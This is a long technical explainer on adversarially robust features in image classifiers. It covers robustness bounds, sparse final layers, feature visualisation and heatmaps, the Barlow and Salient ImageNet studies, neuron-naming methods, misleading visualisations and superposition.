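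Goh used the L2 formula to plot linear features for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. The features were the singular vectors of the data, which are patterns of pixel weights ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. For each pattern, ‖w‖ is one divided by the standard deviation of the pictures along it, so the patterns with the least variation lose the most under attack. Fine, high-frequency patterns were both less useful and less robust. No single pattern was clearly both useful and non-robust, so Goh had to build such a feature by adding many fragile patterns, each with the sign that matched its slight correlation with a class. Measuring features one at a time can therefore miss a non-robust signal that a linear predictor could form by combining them.

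### Bounds for deep features

No formula gives the worst perturbation for a feature deep inside a network, so researchers search for it with PGD, minimizing y · f(x + δ). The true worst perturbation lowers the feature's agreement with the label at least as much as the one PGD finds, so the average of y · f(x + δ) after the attack is an upper bound on γ, apart from sampling error. If that average is −0.1, the feature is not robust. An average of 0.2 doesn't prove that the feature is robust, because γ could still be negative.

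More attack steps and several random starts bring the bound closer to the true value. Gradient attacks can still fail on networks like ResNets, where each penultimate activation is an average of ReLU outputs. If every output in the average is zero, the gradient is also zero and gives the attack no direction for raising the feature. This is gradient masking in a single unit, and a gradient-free attack is a useful check for it.

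Attacking every feature takes a lot of compute. Finding the lowest and highest values of 2,048 features on 1,000 pictures with 20 steps each takes about 82 million forward and backward passes, roughly as many as 64 epochs of standard training on ImageNet. These two values per picture are enough to compute each feature's γ for every class. For example, γ for "dog" is the average of the lowest values on dog pictures and the negated highest values on all other pictures. Attacking only the features that the final predictor uses takes less compute.

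Tsilivis and Kempe limited computation by testing each feature with a one-step FGSM attack. Their features come from the neural tangent kernel, a formula that describes how a very wide network learns. They split the kernel's prediction into a sum and treated each term as a feature. On cars and planes from CIFAR-10, the terms with the most weight in the kernel tended to be robust, and many others were useful but fragile. One gradient step is a weak attack on a curved function, so some features that seemed robust might fail under a stronger attack.

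A lower bound on γ requires a limit on how fast the feature can change. A Lipschitz constant L is a number such that moving the input by a distance ε never changes the feature by more than Lε. It follows that

γ ≥ ρ − Lε.

For a linear feature, the smallest such L is ‖w‖, and the bound is exact. For a deep network, *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing the smallest L is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always works. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) uses the simplest substitute, multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch its input. If a network has 20 layers and each can stretch its input by a factor of up to 1.5, the product is about 3,325. With ρ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.25, this guarantees only that γ is above −831, which is useless for a feature whose values mostly lie between −3 and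 3.

The product is so large because it assumes that every layer stretches the same perturbation by the maximum amount. *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2020) describes a method for computing tighter bounds. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* also improves on the product, by a factor of up to 8, but the results for image networks remain extremely large. The steepest slope seen on real pictures may be smaller than the true L, so using it instead would guarantee nothing. For most deep features, then, the attack gives the only informative bound.

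The Lipschitz argument can still help to choose features. In *Robust Feature Inference*, Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023) prove a similar lower bound for combinations of penultimate activations, under a simple noise model, and look for the combinations that maximise it. In practice, they find the directions along which the activations vary independently. They score each direction for each class by multiplying the variance along it by the square of the class's weight in that direction. On CIFAR-10, they keep the ten best directions per class and remove the rest from the final layer.

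For an adversarially trained ResNet-18, this raised accuracy under an L∞ attack of 8/255 from 42.2% to 43.3% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 83.2%. For a standard network, accuracy under attack rose from 1.0% to only 4.4%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 95.3% to 88.5%. The penalty in their bound is the same for every direction, so the score ranks directions by usefulness alone. This probably explains the small gain, since robust directions score higher only to the extent that directions with large variance are also robust. Tsilivis and Kempe measured robustness directly, but keeping only the robust features of a standard model's kernel did not give a predictor that was both accurate and robust either.

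### Choosing a layer

The penultimate layer is the natural place to start, because the model's own classifier already reads it linearly. Other layers may suit other purposes, and Engstrom and colleagues devised a ratio that compares them without measuring every unit. If f(x) now stands for all the activations of a layer, the ratio is

R(f) = E[ max over x′ near x₁ of ‖f(x′) − f(x₁)‖ ] / E[ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ].

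The numerator is the average distance an attack can move the layer's activations by changing a picture x₁ within a small ball around it. The denominator is the average distance between the activations of two pictures drawn at random. If R is 0.1, an attack moves the activations a tenth as far as replacing the picture with another one does. If R is near 1, a tiny perturbation can move them about as far as replacing the picture.

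Engstrom and colleagues introduced the ratio to explain why some networks are good at style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another. They measured the first four layers of four ImageNet networks. The early layers of VGG16 and AlexNet, two older networks with standard training, were almost as robust as those of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Style transfer using a single layer worked with the early layers of the older networks but failed with their later ones. Every layer of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was robust, and style transfer gave reasonable results even with its last layer.

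A sensible way to choose a layer for extraction is to compute R for several layers and take the latest one where R is still low, since later layers usually separate the classes better. R is computed without labels, so a layer with a low R can still contain nothing useful. It is also an average over the whole layer, so it can miss a few very fragile units. The measured R is a lower bound because the attack may not find the largest movement, so a low value from a weak attack can be misleading.

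*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) uses the numerator alone as its adversarial sensitivity score. Without the denominator, the score depends on the scale of the activations, so it is better for comparing datasets on one network than for comparing layers. For a robust ImageNet model, the score was 1.27 on ImageNet pictures and 15.7 on enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures, so a layer that is robust on the training data may be far less robust on other pictures.

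### The elastic net

A standard final layer for ImageNet has 2,048 weights for each of 1,000 classes, over two million in all. Nobody can read that many, so the aim is to find a layer in which most weights are exactly zero. The usual tool is the elastic net, which minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the weights:

average loss + λ · [ (1 − α)/2 · ‖W‖₂² + α · ‖W‖₁ ].

‖W‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. This part of the penalty produces zeros because it grows at a fixed rate as a weight moves away from zero, so the weight stays at zero unless moving it would reduce the loss faster than that. ‖W‖₂² is the sum of the squared weights. It discourages large weights and makes strongly correlated features enter the model together, whereas with the first part alone the model might include only one of them, chosen almost arbitrarily. α sets the mix of the two parts and λ sets the strength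 of the penalty. Features need to be standardised first, because a feature recorded on a small scale would otherwise need a large weight and be penalised more for the same contribution.

The effect is easiest to see with squared error as the loss and uncorrelated features. Each weight is then the feature's ρ, moved towards zero by λα but not past it, and divided by 1 + λ(1 − α). With α = 0.99 and three features, the weights are:

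| λ | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

This series of solutions is called a regularisation path. It starts at a λ high enough to make every weight zero, and features enter as λ falls, until nearly all are in use. One then picks the point that best balances accuracy against the number of features. The order in which features enter is a rough ranking of how much they help.

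The elastic net's rule resembles the soft-thresholding of the best robust classifier for Gaussian data, but that classifier shrinks the raw means, so it penalises precise but fragile coordinates most. The elastic net subtracts the same amount from every standardised feature, however fragile it is. It selects features for their usefulness, so any robustness has to come from the features themselves.

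### Sparse layers on ImageNet

*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) made this practical for large networks by introducing a GPU solver. Older elastic-net software could not handle a million images with 2,048 features each. The new solver stores one number per class for each image instead of a full gradient, and starts each fit from the previous solution on the path. With α at 0.99 and 100 values of λ, the full ImageNet path took about six hours on one GPU. On 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the solver took 33 minutes, compared with almost 13 hours for the standard package on a CPU. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) applies the same solver, with the same α, to standardised scores for human-readable concepts.

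Wong and colleagues found accurate ImageNet layers that use only about 20 of the 2,048 features per class. For their main comparisons, they chose the sparsest layer whose validation accuracy was within five percentage points of the best, both for a standard ResNet-50 and for one adversarially trained at an L2 radius of 3. Accuracy on unaltered test images fell from 74.0% to 72.2% for the standard network and from 61.2% to 60.0% for the robust one.

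They then tested whether people could use a sparse layer to predict what the model would do. This study used only the robust ResNet-50, with a different sparse layer from the one above. That layer was 57.65% accurate and used an average of 39.18 features per class. In each task, annotators saw five features chosen at random from those with substantial weight for one class. Each feature appeared as a synthetic picture that strongly activates it, next to its weight. The annotators were not told the class name and had to choose which of three photographs best matched the features. The correct answer was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for that class.

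Over 1,000 tasks for each layer, annotators chose correctly 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one. Guessing would give 33.3%. With the sparse layer, they did better when the correct photograph belonged to the class (72.2%), but also beat chance when it did not (57.3%). So they were predicting the model's behaviour to some extent, not just recognising the object.

Part of this advantage arises because the annotators saw five features from each layer, which is a much larger share of the sparse layer's 39 or so per class than of the other layer's 2,048. The study is therefore stronger evidence that sparse layers summarize a decision well than that their individual features are clearer. It did not include a standard network, so it can't show whether robust features are easier to understand than standard ones.

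Wong and colleagues also used sparse layers to find mistakes. For over 30% of the sparse ImageNet layer's errors, setting a single feature to zero corrected the prediction. In about 71% of misclassified pictures, annotators agreed that the pattern behind the wrong label was visible, compared with 17% for a random feature. In another experiment, pasting a chain-link fence into photographs made the model label them "ballplayer".

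A sparse layer is a new predictor, so it may not share the original model's faults. One test on text suggests that at least some carry over. Wong and colleagues examined a language model that its developers had retrained to stop treating mentions of religion and other identities as signs of abuse. The sparse layer showed that the model now treated these words as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to abusive comments changed the sparse model's prediction to harmless 74.4% of the time, and the original model's 62.2% of the time.

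### Why ten features are not enough for the robust model

One result in the same work doesn't fit the idea that a robust model relies on a few strong signals. Wong and colleagues kept only the ten features with the largest weights for each class, then tried the remaining features without those ten:

| Features used | Standard, dense | Standard, sparse | Robust, dense | Robust, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
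| All | 74.0% | 72.2% | 61.2% | 60.0% |
| Top ten per class | 58.5% | 69.8% | 29.0% | 45.8% |
| All except the top ten | 55.2% | 10.8% | 34.7% | 19.8% |

The sparse standard model keeps nearly all its accuracy with ten features per class, whereas the sparse robust model loses 14 points.

Some of the gap may come from the choice of layers. The layer in the annotator study used 39 features per class and was less accurate than the robust layer in the table. If both lie on the same path, the layer in the table uses more than 39 features per class. Ten features would then be a small part of that layer, and the figure of about 20 features per class would describe the standard network better than the robust one.

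The robust model probably needs more features because each one is less specific. Adversarial training removes many fine details that separate similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. The remaining features are coarser and common to many classes, so it takes several together to identify one class. The results on Places-10, a set of ten easily distinguished kinds of scene, fit this explanation. With just the top ten features, the robust model's accuracy fell only slightly, from 77.8% to 76.6%. Without those ten, it still reached 40.2%, while the standard model fell to the 10% expected from guessing. Nobody has tested the explanation directly, for example by comparing the two networks at the same number of features per class.

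Anyone who explains a robust model by listing its top features should also report the model's accuracy using those features alone. For this ImageNet model, a list of ten features leaves out too much. The comparison used only unaltered pictures, so it doesn't show how well a sparse layer resists attacks.

### Attacking the finished predictor

Fitting a linear layer to robust features does not guarantee a robust predictor. Suppose two linear features have usefulness 0.6 and 0.5 and weight vectors of length 0.8. At an L2 radius of 0.25, their γ values are 0.4 and 0.3, so both are robust. Suppose also that the weight vectors are perpendicular but the features have a correlation of 0.98, as the brightness of two neighbouring pixels might. The least-squares predictor gives the first feature a weight of 2.78 and the second −2.22, because subtracting one from the other cancels most of the noise they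 share. Rescaled to variance one, the combination has a usefulness of 0.75, higher than either feature alone. But its weight vector has length 3.8, so its γ is 0.75 − 0.95, or about −0.2, and it is not robust.

The negative weight causes the problem. If all weights are positive, a sum of robust features is also robust, because the worst change for the whole sum can't do more damage than the worst changes for each feature combined. Even then, γ is an average over inputs, so it can be positive while an attack still changes the predicted label of many individual pictures.

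Features with negative γ can also combine into a robust predictor. For example, suppose 25 uncorrelated features have perpendicular weight vectors of length 0.8 and a usefulness of 0.1 each. At an L2 radius of 0.25, each has a γ of −0.1. Their sum, rescaled to variance one, has a usefulness of 0.5 and a weight vector that is still 0.8 long, so its γ is 0.3. The sum is more robust because the L2 adversary has to divide one perturbation among all 25 features. Discarding every feature with a negative γ would lose this predictor, and making a layer sparser may reduce robustness for the same reason. An L∞ adversary would not have to divide its perturbation if the features used different pixels.

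For deep features, Nern and colleagues prove a condition under which an attack cannot change a prediction. For each other class, they divide the gap between the top class's score and that class's score by the distance between the two classes' weight vectors. The label stays the same if the attack can't move the penultimate activations by more than the smallest of these values. With a gap of 2 and weight vectors that differ by 0.5, for example, the value is 4. The condition is strict. When they fitted a new layer for CIFAR-10 to a robust CIFAR-100 model, it held for only 13.4% of the test pictures, although 42.2% were classified correctly under attack. They also had to estimate the movement with an attack, so the condition is not a certificate in practice.

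The condition explains why smaller weights help. In the same experiment, adding a penalty on squared weights reduced the rise in loss under attack from 0.74 to 0.46.

Robustness mostly disappeared when Nern and colleagues fitted a CIFAR-10 layer to a robust ImageNet model. The result labelled 92% of unaltered pictures correctly but only 16% under attack. With a layer for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, accuracy fell from 87% to 0%. The high sensitivity scores were a sign of this weakness, but ordinary accuracy was not. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) proves that, for data made of sparse combinations of patterns, a layer fitted to ordinary inputs inherits robustness if each hidden unit responds to just one pattern, a condition that a real network can easily violate.

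One can also train the new layer on attacked pictures while keeping the network frozen. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) found that this can't replace robust features. With this training, the new layer on a standard network still stayed below 5% accuracy under L∞ attacks of 8/255. The training did help on a robust Swin network tested with Caltech256, a set of photographs of everyday objects, but it supplied only 13% of the final accuracy under attack. An ordinary fit to the robust features provided the rest.

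However the new layer is fitted, the test attack must perturb the pixels, using the new predictor's loss computed through both the frozen network and the new layer. Reusing adversarial images made for the original classifier is not enough. Singh and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 with PGD on CIFAR-10 and modified only its final layer. The modified model classified 46.0% of adversarial images correctly when the attack targeted the original model, but 43.3% when it targeted the modified model.

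## Finding out what each feature represents

Once a feature has passed the tests of usefulness and robustness, researchers still need to find out what it responds to. They search for pictures that produce chosen activations, or mark the part of a picture where the feature is active. Both methods work much better on robust models, although a recognisable picture is weaker evidence of what the feature represents than it seems.

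### Inverting a representation

Inversion takes the penultimate activations of one picture and searches for another picture that produces the same ones. If R(x) is the full list of penultimate activations for input x, the steps are:

1. Choose a target picture x₂ and save R(x₂).
2. Choose a starting picture x₁, such as an unrelated photograph or random noise.
3. Change x₁ by a perturbation δ that reduces the distance ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖, following the gradient.
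4. Repeat step 3 many times, then look at x₁ + δ.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) ran the search for 10,000 steps. They capped the L2 length of δ at 1,000, but two pictures of ImageNet size can't be more than 388 apart, so the search was effectively unlimited. They mainly used Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "bird". Their standard ResNet-50 labelled 98.01% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 4.74% under an L2 attack of radius 3. Their robust ResNet-50 scored 92.39% and 81.91%.

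With the standard network, the result often looked like the starting picture, even though its activations nearly matched the target's. With the robust network, the result resembled the target in its main features, whatever the starting picture. This also worked for targets from ImageNet classes that were not in the training data.

Robustness explains part of the difference. If small changes can't move the activations far, matching the activations of a very different picture takes a large change. Engstrom and colleagues confirmed this by limiting the size of δ. The standard network's activations came close to the target's after a small change, but the robust network's did so only when the limit was far above the training radius. But the definition of robustness doesn't rule out a large change that is meaningless noise. They observed that the result looks like the target but didn't prove that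 it must.

Other evidence suggests that robust activations match human judgements of similarity more closely. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tests versions of CLIP, a model that converts pictures and texts into comparable lists of numbers. In one dataset, people had chosen which of two pictures was more like a third. A standard CLIP model matched their choices 87.2% of the time, and two adversarially trained versions matched them 90.6% and 92.3% of the time. For DINO, another image model, adversarial training raised the match only from 90.2% to 90.9%.

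### Maximising one feature from a seed picture

Inversion shows what the activations record together, but not which feature records what. To study a single feature, researchers change a seed picture so as to raise that feature as far as possible:

1. Choose the feature and a seed, which can be a photograph, a plain grey picture or noise.
2. Compute the gradient of the feature with respect to the picture.
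3. Move the picture a small step in the direction that raises the feature fastest, and repeat. Engstrom and colleagues took 200 steps.
4. Start again from other seeds and check whether the same pattern appears.

In the robust network, the same recognisable pattern appeared from different seeds. It also appeared in the test photographs that activated the feature most. In the standard network, the result often resembled the seed or contained patterns that nobody could identify.

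The two-coordinate example from earlier shows why. The standard classifier had weights of 0.33 on A and 30 on B. Moving an input one unit in the direction that raises the classifier's output fastest therefore changes B by almost 1 and A by about 0.01, so the search mostly shows the fragile signal. The robust classifier had weights of 0.28 on A and 0 on B, so the same search changes only A.

People who visualise standard networks usually add image priors, which are assumptions about what a picture should look like. They may shift and rotate the picture at random between steps, or search only among natural-looking pictures. Priors make the results look better, but they also make it hard to tell whether a pattern comes from the network or the prior. Even with priors, the penultimate features of GoogLeNet, an older standard network, did not show consistent concepts. A robust network needs no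 prior during the search because its designer already imposed one in training by choosing the perturbation set.

Stopping the search early adds the feature to a photograph without destroying the rest of it. Engstrom and colleagues added stripes or red limbs to animals by stopping as soon as the chosen feature was larger than all the others.

### Drawing a heatmap

In a ResNet-50, each feature's penultimate activation is the average of its own 7 × 7 grid of numbers. To draw a heatmap for a given picture, one rescales the feature's grid to run from 0 to 1, enlarges it to the size of the picture, and overlays it in colour. This requires a single pass through the network and no search.

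Each cell of the grid covers a block of 32 × 32 pixels, and pixels outside the block also affect it, so the outline is rough. Rescaling also hides how strongly the feature responds, so a picture that barely activates it can have as bright a spot as one that activates it strongly.

### Barlow: describing where a model fails

Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, combined these tools in a method called Barlow. It describes the pictures on which a classifier tends to fail, using features from a ResNet-50 trained at an L2 radius of 3. The classifier under inspection can be that network or a different one. The method works as follows:

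1. Group the pictures by their true label, to study missed objects, or by the inspected model's prediction, to study false alarms.
2. Record for each picture whether the inspected model was wrong, and extract the 2,048 robust features.
3. Keep the 20 features with the highest mutual information with failure, which measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about whether the model fails.
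4. Fit a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is feature 1456 below 0.36?", with at most three questions in a row.
5. Report the branches that have a high error rate and contain a large share of all the errors.
6. Show an engineer the feature behind each question, using the photographs that activate it most, their heatmaps, and "feature attacks", which are the same photographs altered to raise the feature.

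The table shows some results for trees with one question, on pictures grouped by true label. The feature descriptions are the researchers' own interpretations of the visualisations.

| Inspected model | Class and condition | Error rate, whole class | Error rate, under the condition | Share of the class's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Purse, buckle feature low | 30.9% | 41.8% | 64% |
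| Standard | Monastery, greenery feature low | 38.6% | 63.5% | 35% |
| Standard | Tiger cat, close-up face feature low | 49.7% | 87.5% | 45% |
| Standard | Baseball, stitching feature low | 10.7% | 30.3% | 97% |
| Standard | Maillot (a swimsuit), water feature high | 65.9% | 75.6% | 48% |
| Robust | Rifle, trigger feature low | 72.2% | 95.6% | 60% |
| Robust | Table lamp, feature for the edge at its base low | 34.2% | 72.5% | 75% |

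The comparison with the whole class understates the contrast between high and low values of the buckle feature. The purse figures imply an error rate of about 21% when the feature was high, half the rate when it was low. Singla and colleagues computed these rates on the same training pictures they used to build the trees, which favours the method somewhat. But each side of the purse split contains over 600 pictures, so chance can't explain a gap of 21 points.

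Across all 1,000 classes, they counted those where the tree's most important branch had an error rate at least ten percentage points above the class's and contained at least a fifth of the class's errors. With images grouped by label and trees limited to one split, 59.6% of classes met both conditions for the standard model and 97.7% for the robust one. With images grouped by prediction, the figures were 21.1% and 78.7%. The robust model's errors are easier to describe partly because the features come from that model.

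In the first five rows of the table, the features come from the robust network but the mistakes are the standard network's. Singla and colleagues therefore treat the features as attributes of the data, and not necessarily as part of the inspected model's reasoning. The standard network might ignore buckles altogether. For example, purses without a visible buckle may more often be far away or half hidden, and that could cause the errors. Testing this would require editing the buckles out of photographs and running the standard network again, which Barlow does not do.

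### Could people understand the features?

Singla and colleagues showed crowd workers 1,200 feature visualisations from Barlow and collected 5,971 answers, five for nearly every visualisation. Over 800 features had average ratings above 3 for both ease of description and confidence. Workers found heatmaps the most useful view in 43% of answers, feature attacks in 18%, and both together in 32%. They found neither useful in 7%.

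These ratings measure how easy the task felt, not whether the descriptions were right. Workers found one feature associated with scuba divers easy to describe, but their descriptions included "glowing faces", "monkey-like" and "square face". Singla and colleagues also measured agreement by how similar the words were, with identical descriptions scoring 1. Short descriptions averaged 0.24 for their five "easy" examples and 0.21 for their five "difficult" ones. Ten examples are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that people can find a feature easy to describe without agreeing on what it is.

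In a second study, 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft each inspected the robust network by examining two groups of pictures. Crowd workers had rated the first group's features as easy. All the participants could describe the features for at least one group, and ten could do so for both. Some had trouble because a feature combined two concepts, such as sky and wires. One participant noticed what looked like a hair detector in the "seat belt" class. The most popular remedy overall was to collect more data.

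Neither study compared robust features with standard ones. Singla and colleagues made that comparison only by eye, for five classes, and found the robust visualisations much clearer.

### Separating core from spurious features

Barlow selects features that predict mistakes, so it can miss a background cue that helps a model get pictures right. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) instead chose features by their contribution to a class. They measured this by multiplying a feature's average activation on pictures that the robust network assigned to the class by its weight for that class. They took the top five features for each of 232 ImageNet classes, 1,160 in all.

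Five workers judged each feature from its top five pictures, heatmaps and feature attacks. A feature counted as core if most workers said it showed the main object, and as spurious if most said it showed a separate object or the background. This gave 1,000 core features and 160 spurious ones, with at least one spurious feature in 93 classes. For "seat belt", "miniskirt" and "space bar", all five features were spurious.

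Singla and Feizi then extended each label to the 65 pictures of the class that activated the feature most. For each spurious feature, new workers compared the five of these pictures with the highest activation to the five with the lowest. In 152 of 160 cases (95%), most workers said that both sets of heatmaps highlighted the same thing. The resulting dataset has 52,521 pictures, with heatmaps that serve as masks for core and spurious regions.

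Unlike Barlow, the masks make it possible to test whether another model depends on a region. Singla and Feizi added random noise to a picture in proportion to the mask and measured how much accuracy fell. A standard ResNet-50 correctly labelled 95.4% of the pictures of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Because the masks are rough, some of the noise meant for the water may have fallen on the bird. Across all classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as on core ones.

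*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extends the masks to all 1,000 classes and over a million pictures, but its list of spurious cues is incomplete. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) examines combinations of a robust ResNet-50's features instead of single ones. It identifies harmful cues in 100 classes, including 46 for which Salient ImageNet had reported none. One of the new cues is eucalyptus leaves for "koala". Inspecting one unit at a time probably misses some cues, although the two projects used different robust networks, which may explain part of the difference.

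### Comparing heatmaps with marked boxes on X-rays

Experts can mark where the disease is in medical images, which allows a check that doesn't depend on whether a picture looks sensible. In *Learning Interpretable Features via Adversarially Robust Optimization*, Khakzar, Albarqouni and Navab (2019) used a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays with labels for 14 conditions. For eight of these conditions, a total of 880 test images also had boxes around the affected area.

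They first trained a network normally, then continued training it with one-step FGSM attacks on half of the images, at an L∞ radius of 0.005. For each condition, they combined the grids of the last layer into one heatmap and kept the area above a threshold. The score was the overlap between this area and the box, divided by the total area the two covered. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. A location counted as correct if its score exceeded a set value.

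Adversarial training improved localisation for an enlarged heart, pneumonia and infiltration (cloudy areas in the lung). It made localisation worse for nodules and changed it little for the other four conditions. Nodules are small, so localisation may have worsened for the same reason that other robust models lose fine detail, though Khakzar and colleagues did not test this. They also did not report accuracy under attack, so we don't know how robust the network became. Each heatmap corresponds to a whole condition, so the study does not show that individual features became clearer.

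### Naming features automatically

Nobody can inspect thousands of features by hand for every model. Early automatic methods needed photographs in which people had outlined every object, material and colour. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) removed that requirement. As *From Colors to Classes* (2025) explains, it takes any set of pictures and any list of words, and uses CLIP to score how well each word fits each picture. It then records a feature's activation on every picture and names the feature after the word whose scores follow the activations most closely.

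Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*, used this kind of naming to study several kinds of training, including adversarial training. In a ResNet-18 trained in the standard way on photographs of places, the names described lines, patterns and textures after the first pass through the data. Names of objects and scenes appeared only later.

The names are often unreliable. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) repeats the naming for a ResNet-50 on 100 random resamples. CLIP-Dissect's names changed more between resamples than the older method's, and included "fostering" and "bibliographic", which are hard to imagine as visual patterns. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), a model simulated each unit's activations from its explanation, and the explanation scored higher the closer the simulated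 activations were to the real ones. Explanations of visual units scored 0.160 when based on the inputs that activated the unit most and 0.140 when based on randomly chosen inputs, so the top examples added very little.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses a more direct test. An image generator draws pictures of the named concept, and the score shows where the unit's average activation on them falls between its lowest and highest averages for all candidate names. For example, if a unit named "buckle" averages 2.0 on pictures of buckles, and its averages for all names range from 0.2 to 2.6, the score is (2.0 − 0.2)/(2.6 − 0.2) = 0.75. If the highest average is for "belt", that would be a better name. However, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) notes that researchers have not agreed on a measure, and that many papers choose one without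 justifying it.

To improve the names, *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to refine them over several rounds, and *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) also gives the naming model contrasting examples. Even a fitting name does not show how a feature affects a prediction. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) found that earlier methods' explanations sometimes described changes that would lower the predicted class's score.

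Robust features may not be necessary if the aim is only to find spurious cues. *SPELUNKA* (2026) uses one model to caption the pictures and another to extract objects, descriptions and settings from the captions. It then tests whether the inspected model associates any of these with a given label. This needs no human labelling, but it can only find cues that appear in the captions.

### When a clear picture misleads

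Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, made the human comparison that the Barlow studies lacked. Participants chose which of two photographs activated a unit more strongly, using nine reference pictures that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The references were either photographs or synthetic pictures made by maximising and minimising the unit's activation. The study tested 84 randomly chosen units from various layers of each of nine models.

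With synthetic reference images, people did significantly better on a robust ResNet-50 than on a standard one, and better than on every other model except GoogLeNet. This is good evidence that adversarial training makes synthetic images more informative. Photographs were still far more helpful, with about 80% of answers correct, compared with 50% for guessing. With photographs, most differences between the models were not statistically significant, so the robust network's advantage may lie more in how well synthetic images show what its units respond to than in how understandable the units are.

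The task was also easy, because the two photographs were among the strongest and weakest activators in all of ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated it for two non-robust networks with slightly less extreme photographs, from the top and bottom 1% of activations. Accuracy fell sharply when the reference images were photographs, and fell close to chance when they were synthetic. Someone may therefore recognise a buckle in a feature's most extreme pictures and still be unable to predict the feature's value on an ordinary photograph. Zimmermann and colleagues did not run the harder task on the robust network.

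Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a visualisation can be completely wrong. They gave a standard network a small circuit that detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic picture. One altered unit still responded to feathers in photographs, but optimising an image to maximise its activation could produce a picture of a doughnut. Altering every unit in the last layer this way lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

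Few people would sabotage a research model like this, but Geirhos and colleagues found a related problem in an unaltered standard network. They compared the activations caused by a synthetic picture of a class with those caused by real photographs of it. In the first two thirds of the layers, these activations differed about as much as those for photographs of unrelated classes. The last layer gave both kinds of image a high score for the class, but the network computed those scores in different ways.

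They also proved that knowing a unit's maximum and minimum, and the inputs that produce them, is not enough to predict its value on other inputs. For neural networks in general, one cannot even tell from this whether a new input's value will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. One exception is a function with a known, small Lipschitz constant, but the provable constants for deep features are far too large for this guarantee to apply.

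Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them. If a feature seems to detect buckles, the next step is to edit the buckles out of new photographs and check that the activation falls, then to try photographs of rings, clasps and coins and check that it stays low.

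## Separating features that are mixed together inside the model

Visualising single units works best when each unit represents one concept. In the Microsoft study of Barlow, some participants had trouble because a unit combined two concepts, such as sky and wires. Any weighted sum of a layer's units is also a feature, and its weights define a direction in the space of activations. Ordinary training does not specifically encourage a network to use a separate unit for each feature, so another direction may separate sky from wires better than any single unit does.

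### Superposition and interference

Suppose a layer has two units, and the network stores two features in it along the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Each unit responds to both features. But the directions are perpendicular, so the next layer can recover each feature without error by taking the right weighted sum of the units. The units here are hard to interpret only because the features are rotated relative to them.

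Superposition is harder to undo. Suppose the network has to store three features in two units. It can place them 120 degrees apart, along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The next layer reads a feature by multiplying the activations by that feature's direction and adding up the products. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU replaces the negative readings with zero, which gives the correct result. But if the other two features are both active with strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. This error, called interference, does little harm as long as the features are sparse, meaning that they are zero on most inputs, because overlapping features are then rarely active at the same time.

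A large layer can hold many directions that overlap only slightly, and the network can cancel the usual interference by subtracting a constant from each reading. Gorton and Lewis explain how an attacker can overcome this. Suppose that 400 other features each overlap a target feature by 0.1. An ordinary picture activates four of them with strength 1, which adds 0.4 to the target's reading, and the network subtracts 0.5, slightly more than needed. An attacker who can change the features by a total L2 length of 0.5 raises all 400 by 0.025. Each change adds only 0.0025 to the target's reading, but together they add 1.0, twice the constant. Changing only the target by the same total length would add just 0.5. The attacker can also repeat this in the next layer, using the false activations from this one.

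Gorton and Lewis tested this account on small networks that pass 100 features through 20 units and then reconstruct them. The sparser the features were, the more of them a network stored and the more damage an attack could do. Vulnerability fell temporarily when the networks stored features in opposite pairs, because opposite features interfere only negatively and the ReLU removes negative readings. Adversarial training made the networks store fewer features at the same sparsity. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about twice as large in the standard network as in the robust one.

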